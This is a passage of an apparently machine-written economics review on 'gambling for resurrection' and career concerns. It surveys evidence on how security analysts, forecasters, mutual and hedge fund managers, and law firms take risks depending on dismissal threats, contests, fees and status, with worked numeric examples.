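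|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 71% | 61% | 87% |
| Outsider | 29% | 39% | 13% |

The outsider gambles and the favourite plays safe if managers can hide their risks, and they do the reverse if they can't. Loss and Renucci find that this reversal also holds when two managers compete directly for one job, provided that the promotion is attractive enough. It has to be attractive because the outsider must work harder on a safe project, where her effort will show in the result. The favourite can slacken on a risky project, so employers in their model monitor her more closely.

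They note that the same model could describe dismissal. An expert just below a dismissal line is in the outsider's position and has to hide the risk. This is easier for a fund manager whose investors see only the yearly return than for a surgeon whose colleagues know how dangerous the operation was.

The trailing fund manager behaves much like an expert gambling for resurrection, but he takes risks to win the prize for coming first, and would do so even if his job were guaranteed for ten years. The expert close to dismissal takes risks to keep her job and needs no other prize.

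The two motives are hard to tell apart in data, because both predict that people with poor results take more risk, and take more of it as the deadline approaches. Many jobs also have both a prize for the best performers and a threshold for dismissal. A fund manager who is behind in the autumn may want to attract the money that flows to the year's best funds, or he may fear that investors will close his.

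The desire to win a contest and the fear of dismissal differ in a few testable ways. Unlike the fear of dismissal, a contest gives the person in second place a reason to gamble however good her reputation. Just above the dismissal line, fear of losing the job makes an expert extremely cautious, while a large enough prize pulls her towards risk. If the leader has a terrible month, a manager who wanted only the promotion can stop gambling, but one about to be fired for his own record still needs a success.

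## Evidence from security analysts and economic forecasters

Security analysts at brokerage firms leave a more complete record than most other experts. They publish forecasts of companies' earnings per share, which a commercial database, I/B/E/S, collects. Researchers can therefore see what each analyst predicted, what other analysts were predicting at the time, what the company actually earned and whether the analyst was still forecasting a year later.

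An analyst's safe choice is a forecast close to the consensus, the average of other analysts' forecasts, and the risky choice is a bold forecast further from it. Investors seem to judge an analyst's ability more by bold forecasts than by ordinary ones. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, cite Kadous and colleagues (2009), who found that a bold forecast raises investors' opinion of an analyst more than an ordinary forecast does if it proves right, and lowers it more if it proves wrong.

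Some researchers measure boldness by the distance between a forecast and the consensus. Others call a forecast bold if it lies above or below both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast. Suppose an analyst predicted $1.00 a share last month and the consensus is now $1.10. On the second measure, a new forecast of $1.20 or $0.95 is bold, and one of $1.05 is not. A forecast of $1.11 is also bold on the second measure, but barely bold on the first because it is only one cent from the consensus.

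### Newcomers who leave the consensus

Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, ranked analysts by accuracy against others who covered the same companies and checked who had disappeared from the database a year later. The least accurate 5% were 3.8 percentage points more likely to disappear than the rest. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them after bold forecasts, even when the two groups were equally accurate. Inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus, as one would expect if they knew this. They also published later, when they could read the other forecasts first, and revised more often.

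Marcelino's master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?* (2015), repeated the test on forecasts from 1983 to 2013. About 10.6% of analysts left the database in an average year. Among the least experienced, the boldest 5% were 3.2 percentage points more likely to leave, though this estimate is uncertain enough that the difference could be due to chance. For analysts with longer records, the difference was about 2 points. Analysts who were both bold and accurate left no more often than others, while those who were bold and inaccurate left much more often, even if they were experienced. Bold analysts were therefore in roughly the same position as the expert just above the dismissal line in the earlier example, who loses her job if she fails and merely keeps it if she succeeds.

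Marcelino scored analysts on three years of forecasts and called them experienced from the fourth year, so the "inexperienced" analysts in this test had exactly three years behind them. The test leaves out analysts who lost their jobs in the first or second year, who probably had the most to fear.

The penalty for boldness may have disappeared. Before 2003, the boldest tenth of analysts were 4.7 percentage points more likely to leave. In later years the difference was close to zero, and bold analysts became more likely to move up to a large brokerage, by about 1 percentage point in a year when only 1.6% of analysts made such a move. Marcelino links the change to rules that American regulators introduced between 2000 and 2003 to stop companies from giving favoured analysts information early, but says there may be other causes.

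Another cause is that departure is a less reliable sign of dismissal than it used to be. Hong and colleagues treated disappearance from the database as dismissal, reasoning that few analysts left for something better. In *Navigating Wall Street*, Cen, Ornthanalai and Schiller (2017) used LinkedIn and similar sites to trace analysts who disappeared between 2007 and 2013. Of the 1,825 they could trace, 32% had joined investment firms such as hedge funds and mutual funds. These analysts had been no less accurate than the colleagues they left behind, and those who went to hedge funds, private equity or venture capital had been more accurate. Bold analysts were more likely than cautious ones to move to investment firms. A researcher who counts every departure as a dismissal will therefore mistake some bold analysts' moves to better jobs for punishment.

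The 32% figure is probably too high because Cen and colleagues started with 3,239 departures but kept only analysts who had found a new job within a year. The moves they could trace to investment firms make up 18% of the original 3,239 departures. They also describe all of these departures as likely to be voluntary because the analysts' brokerages hadn't closed, but a firm that stays open can still fire people.

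Cen and colleagues found a penalty for inaccuracy, whereas Marcelino found none after 2003. In their data, the least accurate 5% of analysts were 3.6 percentage points more likely to disappear, almost the same as in the original study. The link between accuracy and keeping the job became clearer when they excluded analysts who had joined investment firms. The most likely reason for the difference from Marcelino is that Cen and colleagues included analysts with only a year or so of forecasts, whom a bad year hurts most.

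Neither measure of boldness distinguishes optimistic forecasts from pessimistic ones. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that, among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus had better careers. A brokerage earns money when clients buy shares and when companies hire it to issue them, so it has reasons to prefer bold forecasts of high profits to bold forecasts of low ones, and part of the penalty for boldness may be a penalty for pessimism.

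### Bold forecasts that are better informed

Analysts who leave the consensus are not always gambling. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, used the second measure of boldness and found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones. Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had been accurate in the past, had more experience or worked for a larger brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. These findings make sense if analysts mostly leave the consensus when they have new information. The analyst in the example who moves from $1.00 to $1.20, past a consensus of $1.10, has presumably learned something that the others don't know or don't believe.

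Clement and Tse also found that herding analysts' revisions predicted their remaining errors better than bold analysts' revisions predicted theirs. If an analyst has used everything she knows, her last revision can't be used to predict her error. Herding analysts therefore seem to leave out some of their information, like the forecaster who expected growth of 3% but published 2.5% to look well informed.

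Boldness therefore rises with experience, as Avery and Chevalier's model of herding careers implies. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts bold newcomers, which these data do not show. It also predicts that old-timers are reluctant to revise, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that experienced analysts revise less often. But experienced analysts may also revise less because their first forecasts were more accurate.

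Economists who forecast the whole economy also become bolder with age. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont studied the forecasts of unemployment, output and other figures that Business Week published at the end of each year, and found that forecasts became more radical and less accurate as forecasters became older and more established. This seems to be because of how forecasters are paid. Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm, told The University of Chicago Magazine that they earn their pay by helping the firm's image or bringing in clients, not by being accurate.

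These economists are established, so they are not gambling for resurrection. They look more like entrants in a forecasting contest, and their reputations can withstand a wrong forecast. An analyst's employer, by contrast, can compare every forecast with reported profit a few months later, and among analysts boldness is associated with accuracy.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeats Lamont's test on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and finds a pattern that contradicts Lamont's, which it attributes to a difference in how the two surveys work. The most obvious difference is that the Philadelphia survey publishes individual forecasts without names, while Business Week printed the names. An economist who exaggerates to get noticed has no reason to do it anonymously. If that is the explanation, both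 results can be right, and together they are better evidence of showmanship than Lamont's result alone.

### Analysts who have fallen behind

*Dynamic forecasting behavior by analysts* (Clarke and Subramanian, 2006) found a U-shaped relationship between analysts' past performance and the boldness of their forecasts. The worst and best performers made the boldest forecasts, while those in the middle stayed near the consensus. The worst performers also faced the highest employment risk, meaning the probability of losing their jobs after poor results.

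In Subramanian and Clarke's model, the value of reputation is convex, which favours boldness, but the risk of dismissal complicates this. An earlier draft, *Dynamic Forecasting Behavior by Analysts* (2004), concluded that analysts who face more employment risk have more reason to herd. The published summary omits that conclusion and links high employment risk with boldness.

Both statements can be true. As in the earlier example of experts on either side of the dismissal line, a stricter employer makes most analysts herd, while the few who have fallen below the standard move away from the consensus. But the left arm of the U has other possible explanations. For example, Zwiebel's weakest managers also leave the standard choice, but to hide their ability.

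Yin and Zhang ranked analysts on accuracy in the first half of the year and examined which of them became bolder in the second half. Their data were 52,022 observations from 1991 to 2007, each covering one analyst and one company. They used the two-sided measure of boldness and allowed for how bold each analyst was initially. They assumed that analysts compete both for a place among the "all-stars" that the magazine Institutional Investor names in each industry and for a share of their own firm's bonuses. At one large bank, all-stars earn 61% more than other analysts of similar experience.

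Analysts who were behind at mid-year became bolder more often than those who were ahead. When industry and firm rankings were both included in the calculation, the odds of becoming bolder were 15% lower for the top-ranked analyst in the industry than for the bottom-ranked one, and 25% lower for the top-ranked analyst in the firm. The effect is modest. If the bottom-ranked analyst had a 30% chance of becoming bolder, the top-ranked one would have a chance of about 27% in the industry ranking and 24% in the firm ranking.

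The size of the effect depends on how much of the year is left.

| Ranking taken at the end of | Odds of becoming bolder, top-ranked against bottom-ranked: all-star race | The same, race within the firm |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 1% lower (indistinguishable from zero) | 20% lower |
| Second quarter | 15% lower | 25% lower |
| Third quarter | 25% lower | 26% lower |

Losing basketball teams also take more risks near the end of a game. Yin and Zhang cite a study of the National Basketball Association in which these teams took about 20% of their shots from three-point range for most of the game and about 33% with three minutes to go.

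Two problems weaken the test a little. When Yin and Zhang replaced their measure with the distance from the consensus, the effect within the firm disappeared and the other effect became small. So laggards may be stepping just outside the consensus more often, without making extreme forecasts. The rankings also give more weight to large companies, so some of the "laggards" may be accurate analysts who cover only small ones.

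Low-ranked analysts may take risks to win higher pay or to keep their jobs. Yin and Zhang point out that their prediction would be the same if the lowest-ranked analyst expected to be fired. Comparing good and bad years for the industry helps to separate the two motives. They found the effect in years of high market activity, mainly 1994 to 2001, but no significant effect in quiet years. Pay gaps are much wider in the busy years. At the same bank, analysts near the top of the pay scale earned 2.6 times as much as those near the bottom in 1990 and 6.1 times in 2000.

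Analysts' jobs were safer during the stock market boom. Hong and Kubik found that dismissals and moves depended less on accuracy in those years, and in Marcelino's data only 2% of analysts left in 1997, against almost 20% in 2003. If laggards had been gambling to save their jobs, they should have gambled most when firms were cutting staff. That they gambled more during the boom suggests they mostly wanted the rewards of success.

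### Cautious newcomers and reckless ones

Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts herd more than experienced ones. Yin and Zhang found a significant response to being behind only among the less experienced half of their sample. A short track record can produce both patterns. As Yin and Zhang note, the findings don't conflict, because the first is about how bold analysts usually are and the second is about how they change after a bad start.

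Observers expect both the newcomer and the veteran from the first section to succeed 40% of the time, but they base this on evidence worth five cases for the newcomer and fifty for the veteran. In this example, their firm dismisses anyone whose expected success rate is below 36% at the next review.

| Record | Expected success rate now | After one more success | After one more failure |
|---|---|---|---|
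| Newcomer, 2 of 5 | 40% | 50% | 33% |
| Veteran, 20 of 50 | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Newcomer after a failure, 2 of 6 | 33% | 43% | 29% |
| Veteran with a bad record, 17 of 51 | 33% | 35% | 33% |

The newcomer stays near the consensus because one failed bold forecast would get him dismissed. The veteran would keep her job after one such failure, so she may follow her own evidence. Suppose the newcomer fails anyway and has one forecast left before the review. Staying near the consensus will now get him dismissed, but a single success would take him to 43% and save his job, so he immediately becomes bold. A veteran equally far below the dismissal threshold would need three successes in a row, so a last bold forecast does little for her.

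Findings about inexperienced analysts therefore depend on which ones a researcher studies. Most are still above the dismissal threshold and have a lot to lose, so an average over the whole group will show herding. A sample of those with a bad first half will show some boldness, though only the ones who could still recover have a reason for it. All-stars have so much reputation that a miss changes little. In Marcelino's data they were about 9 percentage points less likely to leave than other analysts, and boldness seemed to do them almost no harm, though there were too few of them to be sure.

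### Telling information from a gamble

A researcher who sees a bold forecast from a struggling analyst can't tell whether he is gambling or has learned something, because both kinds of forecast look the same and either may come true. Only the analyst knows his honest best estimate. Researchers have to work with averages over many forecasts, and the average accuracy of bold forecasts is a poor guide to how many are gambles. Suppose that a bold forecast based on real information beats a typical herding forecast 60% of the time, and that a gamble does so 40% of the time. Bold forecasts will then look better on average as long as fewer than half of them are gambles. Clement and Tse's finding that bold forecasts are more accurate on average is therefore consistent with many of them being gambles.

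Yin and Zhang measured how much analysts' accuracy improved when they became bolder. They scored accuracy from 0, for the worst forecast of a company's profits, to 1 for the best. Moving from herding to bold forecasts was associated with a gain of 0.031 among analysts ahead in their industry at mid-year, but only 0.012 among those behind. To check whether the laggards were simply worse analysts, Yin and Zhang looked at the same two groups' changes in boldness between the end of one year and the start of the next, when nobody was yet behind for the new year. The gains were then 0.033 for the leaders and 0.030 for the laggards, so the laggards' boldness was about as well informed as the leaders' before they had a deficit to make up.

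This is the best evidence in the literature on analysts that falling behind changes why people are bold, and it gives a rough idea of how much. If an informed change is worth 0.030 and a gamble is worth nothing, the laggards' gain of 0.012 means that about 60% of their changes were gambles. If a gamble does as much harm as an informed change does good, the share is 30%. But the laggards' gain was still slightly above zero, so by this measure their bold forecasts were no worse than the herding forecasts they replaced. Nobody has shown that these forecasts hurt clients, as gambling for resurrection is supposed to do.

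Investors might still lose by putting too much trust in bold forecasts from analysts who are behind in September. Yin and Zhang cite earlier work in which share prices moved more after bold forecasts, and investors have no easy way to discount those from trailing analysts.

Another test is whether forecasters exaggerate. An honest forecaster is too high as often as too low. In the earlier contest, the forecaster's best estimate of economic growth was 3%, but he published 3.24% to stand out from a consensus of 2%. Growth will turn out below his forecast about 63% of the time, so anyone with enough of his forecasts could detect the exaggeration without knowing his evidence. Marcelino cites a 2006 study by Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati that reported this kind of "anti-herding" among analysts. The test can't identify the motive, though, since contests and threatened jobs both push forecasts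 away from the consensus. It also needs a long run of forecasts, which an analyst near dismissal is unlikely to have.

The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on dismissed analysts. Analysts stop forecasting once they are fired, so the only low-ranked analysts in studies that compare the two halves of a year are those whose employers kept them. Those employers may have known something good about them that the rankings missed. Researchers also don't know each firm's threshold for dismissal or how close to it an analyst thinks he is, so they can't separate analysts just above it from those just below. They use rank in forecast accuracy as a proxy for dismissal risk, although brokerages also care about client votes and the banking business an analyst brings in.

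Nguyen, Cheong and colleagues (2024) studied analysts who found work at another brokerage after their own had closed. Because the whole firm had shut, they had not necessarily done anything wrong. In their new jobs, their forecasts were more pessimistic than their colleagues', lower than the profits that followed, and less accurate than before. These forecasts are hard to see as a gamble, even though their distance from the consensus would make many of the analysts look bold. If Hong and Kubik are right about what brokerages reward, a forecaster hoping to impress a new employer would do better with optimism.

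## Evidence from fund managers

Fund managers leave a fuller record than analysts. Their funds report a return every month, so researchers can measure how much risk a manager took as well as how well she did. Some of that risk comes from the stock market as a whole. When the market falls, nearly every share fund falls with it, and few clients blame the manager. Unsystematic risk is the part of a fund's ups and downs that the market doesn't explain. A manager who puts a third of the money into one industry takes on this kind of risk, much as an analyst does with a risky recommendation.

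### Why young managers stayed close to the crowd

Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, followed 453 people who were each running an American share fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted managers as dismissed if, a year later, they no longer ran the fund and were managing less money elsewhere or none. That happened in 15.5% of cases. This definition includes some people who left by choice, but those who disappeared from the industry had performed worse than any other group.

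A manager of average age, about 44, who trailed the market by ten percentage points was 7 percentage points more likely to lose his job. For a manager ten years younger, the same bad year raised the likelihood by 14 percentage points. This fits the earlier argument about short track records, but Chevalier and Ellison point out that it could also mean older managers are harder to remove.

Bad years also affected young managers' job security much more than good years did. For managers under 45, each percentage point by which a fund trailed the market, after adjusting for its market risk, raised the probability of dismissal by 1.72 percentage points, while each point by which it beat the market lowered that probability by only 0.32. For older managers the figures were 0.23 and 0.40, a difference that could be due to chance.

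Suppose a manager who matches the market has a 15% chance of dismissal and is considering a bet that will put him five points above or below it.

| Result for the year | Chance of dismissal, under 45 | Chance of dismissal, 45 or older |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points below the market | 23.6% | 16.2% |
| Level with the market | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 5 points above the market | 13.4% | 13.0% |
| Even bet between 5 below and 5 above | 18.5% | 14.6% |

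An even bet makes the young manager's job less safe but hardly affects the older manager's. If the young manager cared only about keeping his job, he would want at least an 84% chance of winning (8.6/10.2), although his clients would gain on average from any chance above 50%.

Employers also seem to have judged managers on how they invested, not only on their results. A 35-year-old whose mix of industries was unusual (one standard deviation further than average from the typical fund's) was 4.5 percentage points more likely to lose his job if he trailed the market than someone with the same return and an ordinary portfolio. If he beat the market, he was still 2 points more likely to lose it, though that estimate is too uncertain to rely on. At 45 the penalties were smaller. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press had criticised his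 large holding of technology stocks and then his move into cash and bonds. The New York Times wrote that his trouble was "not his underperformance, but how he did it". The fund had beaten 80% of growth funds in 1995.

Young managers behaved as one would expect given these penalties. A manager ten years older than average took about 7% more unsystematic risk, and one ten years younger than average held a mix of industries about 11% closer to the typical fund's. These differences are modest, and age, fund size, fund type and year together explained only 8% to 18% of the variation in these measures.

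All this evidence supports the theory's prediction that people above the dismissal line avoid risk. Even the young manager in the example, who has trailed by ten points, has only a 32% chance of dismissal, so he will probably keep his job and has plenty to lose. Chevalier and Ellison's sample probably contains few managers who were nearly certain to be fired, and an average over the whole sample wouldn't show what those few did.

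### When older managers lost their security

Chung (2017), in *Three Essays in Financial Economics*, repeated the comparison on American share funds from 1992 to 2014 and found that the age pattern had reversed. Younger managers took less risk than older ones before 2000, as in the original study, but more afterwards. Their monthly returns deviated from what their benchmarks predicted by about 0.23 percentage points more than older managers' did, compared with an average deviation of about 1.1 points for all managers.

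The yearly chance of dismissal also doubled, from 7% to 14%, and older managers faced most of the extra scrutiny. After 2000, a one-point drop in annual performance raised an older manager's chance of dismissal by 3.3 points and a younger manager's by 0.56. Chung links the loss of job security to slower growth in the industry, competition from index funds and a shift from ordinary savers to institutional clients.

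The change in young managers' behavior is better evidence than either period gives by itself, because managers who were just timid should have stayed timid. Chung also found that clients' money followed performance in much the same way for both age groups, before and after 2000, so the rewards for success can't easily explain the change. The threat of dismissal, however, did change along with risk-taking. The result holds for funds with a single manager, where it is clear who was in charge.

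The comparison still covers only two periods, and a lot else changed around 2000. It is also unclear why employers would come to learn more from a veteran's bad year than from a beginner's, since under the thin-record argument they should learn less. Perhaps they were dismissing veterans to save money rather than because a bad year taught them anything. Veterans presumably cost more, and replacing a well-paid manager who trails a cheap index fund is an obvious way to save.

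New managers may take a different kind of risk, which neither study measures. *An Equilibrium Model of Career Concerns, Investment Horizons, and Mutual Fund Value* (Van Binsbergen, Han and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a good investment can take years to pay off. A manager who trades frequently learns sooner whether she is any good, and so do her clients. If the results are good, clients invest more with her while she still has a career ahead of her, and if they are bad, she leaves the industry and loses little more. Being able to leave limits her loss, much as limited liability limits a bank owner's. An established manager gains less from early results and can wait for slower, more profitable investments.

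In 59 years of American data, new and small funds traded more than old and large ones, and clients' money responded more strongly to the results of funds that traded a lot. High-turnover funds added almost no value, while low-turnover funds added a great deal. The data fit the career explanation, but they don't rule out that small funds trade more because their orders move prices less.

### Falling behind at midyear

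Researchers studying fund managers often rank funds by their return from January to June, then compare how much each fund's returns vary in the second half of the year with how much they varied in the first. Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) did this for mutual funds and found that those behind at midyear raised their risk relative to those ahead.

This pattern looks like gambling for resurrection, but competition for clients' money would also produce it. In Chung's data before 2000, moving up one percentile within the top fifth of funds brought in an extra 2.2% of assets, while the worst funds had no reliable outflow. A mid-ranked manager therefore had much to gain and little to lose from a risky bet in autumn.

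Cen, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Fund Flows and Income Risk of Fund Managers*, matched managers of American share funds to census records of earnings and found that pay depends mainly on how much money a manager looks after. They also found that when clients withdraw large sums, the chance that a manager will leave her job and suffer a substantial fall in income rises by 4 percentage points, and that withdrawals affect this risk more than the fund's returns do.

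Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) separated the two motives by asking when managers' jobs were in danger. When jobs were fairly safe, managers who were behind at midyear took more risk than the leaders in the second half, presumably to catch up. When dismissal was a serious threat, they cut their risk relative to the leaders. Similarly, analysts who had fallen behind became bolder mainly in boom years. A general fear for one's job seems to make people in both professions careful.

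Very poor performers may be an exception. *Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2011) found a U-shaped relationship between performance and risk in a large sample of mutual fund managers, as Clarke and Subramanian did among analysts. Managers far behind or far ahead of their peers raised their risk, while those in between did not. Among managers with similar records, those with more employment risk took less investment risk. Yet the U was steeper for funds with younger managers, who face more employment risk.

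Both findings can be true, as with analysts, because a stricter employer makes most people more careful but puts more of them below the dismissal line. Managers then take less risk on average as employment risk rises, while the U gets steeper at its left end. Kempf and colleagues' laggards could be managers who were behind but still had a job to protect.

I find this reading plausible, but the midyear test can't confirm it, because researchers don't know how badly a fund manager or an analyst must perform to be dismissed. A manager whose fund ranks in the bottom tenth may be quite safe if she did well last year.

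### Hedge funds and the high-water mark

Hedge funds are private funds for wealthy people and institutions, and they can borrow and bet on falling prices more freely than most funds. Most hedge fund managers earn a fee on the money they manage, and a performance fee only on profits that take the fund above its previous peak, called the high-water mark.

A high-water mark has two opposite effects on a manager who has lost money. Suppose a fund began the year at 100 and has fallen to 95 by June, and its manager earns 20% of profits. He can avoid risk and keep the fund at 95 for the rest of the year, or take a bet with equal chances of leaving it at 105 or 85. The table gives his average performance fees over this year and the next, ignoring the small amount that the fees take out of the fund.

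| Fund's return next year | No mark, plays safe | No mark, gambles | High-water mark, plays safe | High-water mark, gambles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.55 |

Without a high-water mark, a manager starts afresh every January and can forget the previous year's losses. With a mark, he has to make them up the next year. If next year will be good enough to bring the fund back above 100 even after a lost bet, he gains nothing by gambling. If next year will be ordinary, a lost bet would leave him below the mark, but he has so little at stake if he plays safe that the gamble is worth 0.65 to him, more than it would be without a mark. A high-water mark should therefore discourage gambling by managers who expect to recover and encourage it by those who are too far down.

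In *Careers and Survival*, Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2000) ran the midyear test on 1989–1998 data for hedge funds and commodity trading advisers, who manage similar funds in futures markets. Among funds in the bottom half of the midyear ranking, 52.5% then increased their volatility by more than the median fund, compared with 47.5% of those in the top half. When they instead compared funds below and above their high-water marks, the figures were 51.1% and 49.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

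Managers responded a little to their rank among other managers and hardly at all to the high-water mark that decided their fees. Managers near the median, rather than the worst performers, raised their risk the most. Brown and colleagues think that fear of closure held the worst performers back. Among hedge funds with similar returns, the more volatile ones were more likely to close, and managers rarely recovered from a closure. Of the 715 offshore hedge fund managers the researchers traced from 1989 to 1995, 278 disappeared from the records before the end of the period, and the researchers found only five cases of a manager coming back.

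Their test includes only funds that reported returns for the whole calendar year, so it leaves out a manager who doubled his bets in August and closed in October. The result therefore covers only poor performers who survived the year, and because gambling for resurrection usually fails, the test is likely to miss many of the managers who tried it.

Jackwerth (2020), in *Delegated Portfolio Management and Risk-Taking of Hedge Funds*, tried to measure how funds' risk-taking varies across the whole range of distances from the high-water mark. A single fund has only twelve monthly returns a year, too few to show how its risk changes as its value falls. Jackwerth therefore divided each fund's returns by its usual volatility, so that cautious and risky funds could be compared, and pooled about 721,000 monthly returns from some 12,000 funds between 1994 and 2018. On the resulting risk measure, a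 value of 1 means that funds at a given distance from the mark were taking their usual amount of risk.

Hedge funds took close to their usual risk at almost every distance from their high-water marks, the values they must exceed to earn performance fees. Managers just below the mark did not increase their risk to reach it, and managers just above did not cut it to protect their fees. Only funds far below their marks took more risk than usual, around May and October. Auditors' figures determine the fees, and most hedge funds are audited in December and some in June, so Jackwerth suggests that managers gamble just early enough for the result to count toward their fees.

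The location fits the example, in which the manager who can't expect to recover has the most to gain. I am less convinced by the timing. Many hedge funds were far below their high-water marks in the autumn of 2008, when prices of all kinds swung violently, and even a fund that changed nothing would have looked unusually risky that October. That crisis might explain much of the peak.

De Figueiredo, Rawley and Shelef (2013), in *Bad Bets*, found a much larger effect. They used changes in incentives that the managers had not caused, which makes it easier to tell whether the incentives changed the managers' behaviour. When managers fell below the value at which they would earn performance fees, their risk rose by 50% on average and their performance fell by 2.3 percentage points. The fall in performance matters because it means the extra risk hurt clients, which few other studies of fund managers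 show. But it is hard to see how Jackwerth could have missed a 50% rise in risk near that value. Until someone explains the difference, I would trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

### Fees or reputation

A manager might gamble after a loss because of his fee contract or because clients are about to leave him. American mutual funds help separate these explanations because they are not allowed to charge the kind of fees hedge funds do, which reward gains without penalising losses. Mutual fund managers still raise risk after falling behind, so such fees can't be the whole explanation. However, mutual fund companies may pay their managers bonuses, and Chevalier and Ellison had no data on those contracts.

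Fees seem to affect risk-taking within the hedge fund industry. In *Tournament behavior in hedge funds*, Aragon and Nanda (2012) found that poor performers increased their risk less when their contract had a high-water mark or when they had a lot of their own money in the fund. In *Risking or Derisking*, Yin and Zhang (2023; not the Yin and Zhang who studied analysts) found that falling from the top of the ranking to the bottom was associated with a rise in monthly volatility of 0.76 percentage points in funds with incentive pay and 0.12 points in funds without it. The 0.76-point rise is substantial, since a typical hedge fund's monthly volatility is about 3 points.

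Aragon and Nanda also found that poor performers increased their risk more when their funds were in greater immediate danger of closing. This is the clearest sign of gambling for resurrection in the studies of hedge funds, and it contradicts the idea that the threat of closure always makes managers careful. In the models of Drechsler and of Lan and colleagues, the threat can lead managers to take either more or less risk, depending on what they would lose if the fund closed.

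Fund managers often have a lot to lose. Yin and Zhang estimated hedge fund managers' expected future earnings, using data on funds from 1994 to 2015. Management fees made up about 39% of the total, performance fees 29% and the managers' own investments 32%. When the share from management fees rose from the 10th to the 90th percentile of funds, volatility over the following year was 0.24 points a month lower, and the chance that the fund would close fell by 5%.

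The management fee is part of the contract, but it makes the manager behave as a valuable reputation would, because he collects it only while clients stay. Yin and Zhang calculated managers' future earnings from a model rather than observing them. The model assumes that a manager earns nothing more from a closed fund except his own investment, but a manager with a good job offer elsewhere would worry less about closure.

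The most recent of these tests, *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (Andrews and Gadgil, 2024), comes from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research. It uses 10,274 yearly records from 2013 to 2022, taken from confidential reports that large hedge funds must file with regulators. Managers can't improve their image by leaving bad months out of a confidential report, as they can with the commercial databases that most earlier studies used. Andrews and Gadgil again found a U-shape, in which both the best and the worst fifth of funds at midyear raised their volatility in the second half, and the worst raised it most. Brown and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the best performers cut their risk.

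The effects are small compared with the average monthly volatility of 4 points. A fund at the bottom of the midyear ranking raised its monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than one at the top. Being below the high-water mark added 0.1 points in the main results, though Andrews and Gadgil give 0.2 in their introduction.

In the worst fifth of funds, volatility rose by 0.2 points more if clients could withdraw everything within a month than if they could withdraw nothing in that time. Funds that depended on a few large investors also took more risk after poor results. These findings suggest that reputation explains the risk-taking better than fees do, because a client's bad opinion leads to a loss for the manager when the client can withdraw.

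Andrews and Gadgil suggest that the worst managers were trying to avoid being fired. Half the funds in their sample held more than $1.1 billion, and they also say that funds of this size are probably far from closure and have well-regarded managers. One poor half-year does not put the manager of a large fund in the position of the expert at 0.35 in the earlier example. He may be trying to stop clients from leaving, which is milder than gambling for his last chance and may be all that this test can detect. The managers' own money did not restrain them here either. Its effect showed up only among the best performers, who took more risk when they had a stake.

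A manager who wants to gamble also needs the means to do so. The worst performers in the Treasury data increased their leverage, the size of their positions relative to clients' money, by ten percentage points more than other funds did. But among funds below their marks, those that already borrowed raised their monthly volatility by 0.1 points less than those that did not. Banks that lend to hedge funds can ask for more collateral or refuse to lend, and they are likely to do so when a manager has lost money and wants to bet more.

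## Evidence on newcomers, outsiders, leaders and failing banks

Gambling for resurrection is hard to test on analysts and fund managers because researchers can't see how close each of them is to dismissal. The threat is easier to observe in other settings. A professor without tenure knows when the university will decide, some war leaders know that defeat means prison, and American regulators close banks according to a measured capital ratio. The people in these settings are also vulnerable for different reasons, some because they have thin records, some because they have bad ones, and others only because they have low status.

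### Low status and convention

Status is the rank that clients and peers give someone, and it depends heavily on whom that person works for and with. An expert can have a high reputation but low status. For example, a divorce lawyer who wins nearly every case may still rank below a mediocre partner at a firm that advises banks.

Sociologists have long suspected that people in the middle of a status order conform the most. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2001) described a study in which Damon Phillips and Ezra Zuckerman tested this on Silicon Valley law firms and Wall Street analysts. It was unconventional for a corporate law firm to practise family law, which the profession looked down on, and for an analyst to advise investors to sell a share, which annoys the company concerned. In both markets, those in the middle were the least likely to depart from convention.

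The explanation is that clients first rule out anyone who doesn't seem a proper member of the profession, and then pick among the rest. Suppose a place on corporate clients' shortlists is worth 100 to a law firm, and a family practice would earn the firm 10.

| Firm's status | Chance of a place on the shortlist, no family law | The same, with family law | Net effect of adding family law |
|---|---|---|---|
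| High | 98% | 95% | gains 7 |
| Middle | 60% | 35% | loses 15 |
| Low | 3% | 2% | gains 9 |

Corporate clients will consider a high-status firm almost whatever it does and will hardly ever consider a low-status one, so only a middle-status firm could lose their consideration through its own behaviour.

The low-status firm has little to lose, like an expert below the dismissal line, but it isn't gambling, because divorces bring in steady fees and it can survive without a lucky success. Nor is it hiding its ability, as Zwiebel's weakest managers do. Advice to sell a share is closer to a risky recommendation, since it can later be checked against the price. Even there, a low-status analyst may give such advice freely because the company's managers never told him much anyway.

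Hong and colleagues found that inexperienced analysts stay close to the consensus, while Phillips and Zuckerman found that low-status analysts depart from convention. "Junior" people can therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on whether they lack experience or status. A newcomer at a famous brokerage has a thin record but fairly high status, and he still hopes for acceptance, which puts him in much the same position as a middle-status firm. Laboratory experiments also suggest that fear of losing status makes middle-status people cautious. Those who felt this fear focused more narrowly and tended to look for a single correct answer.

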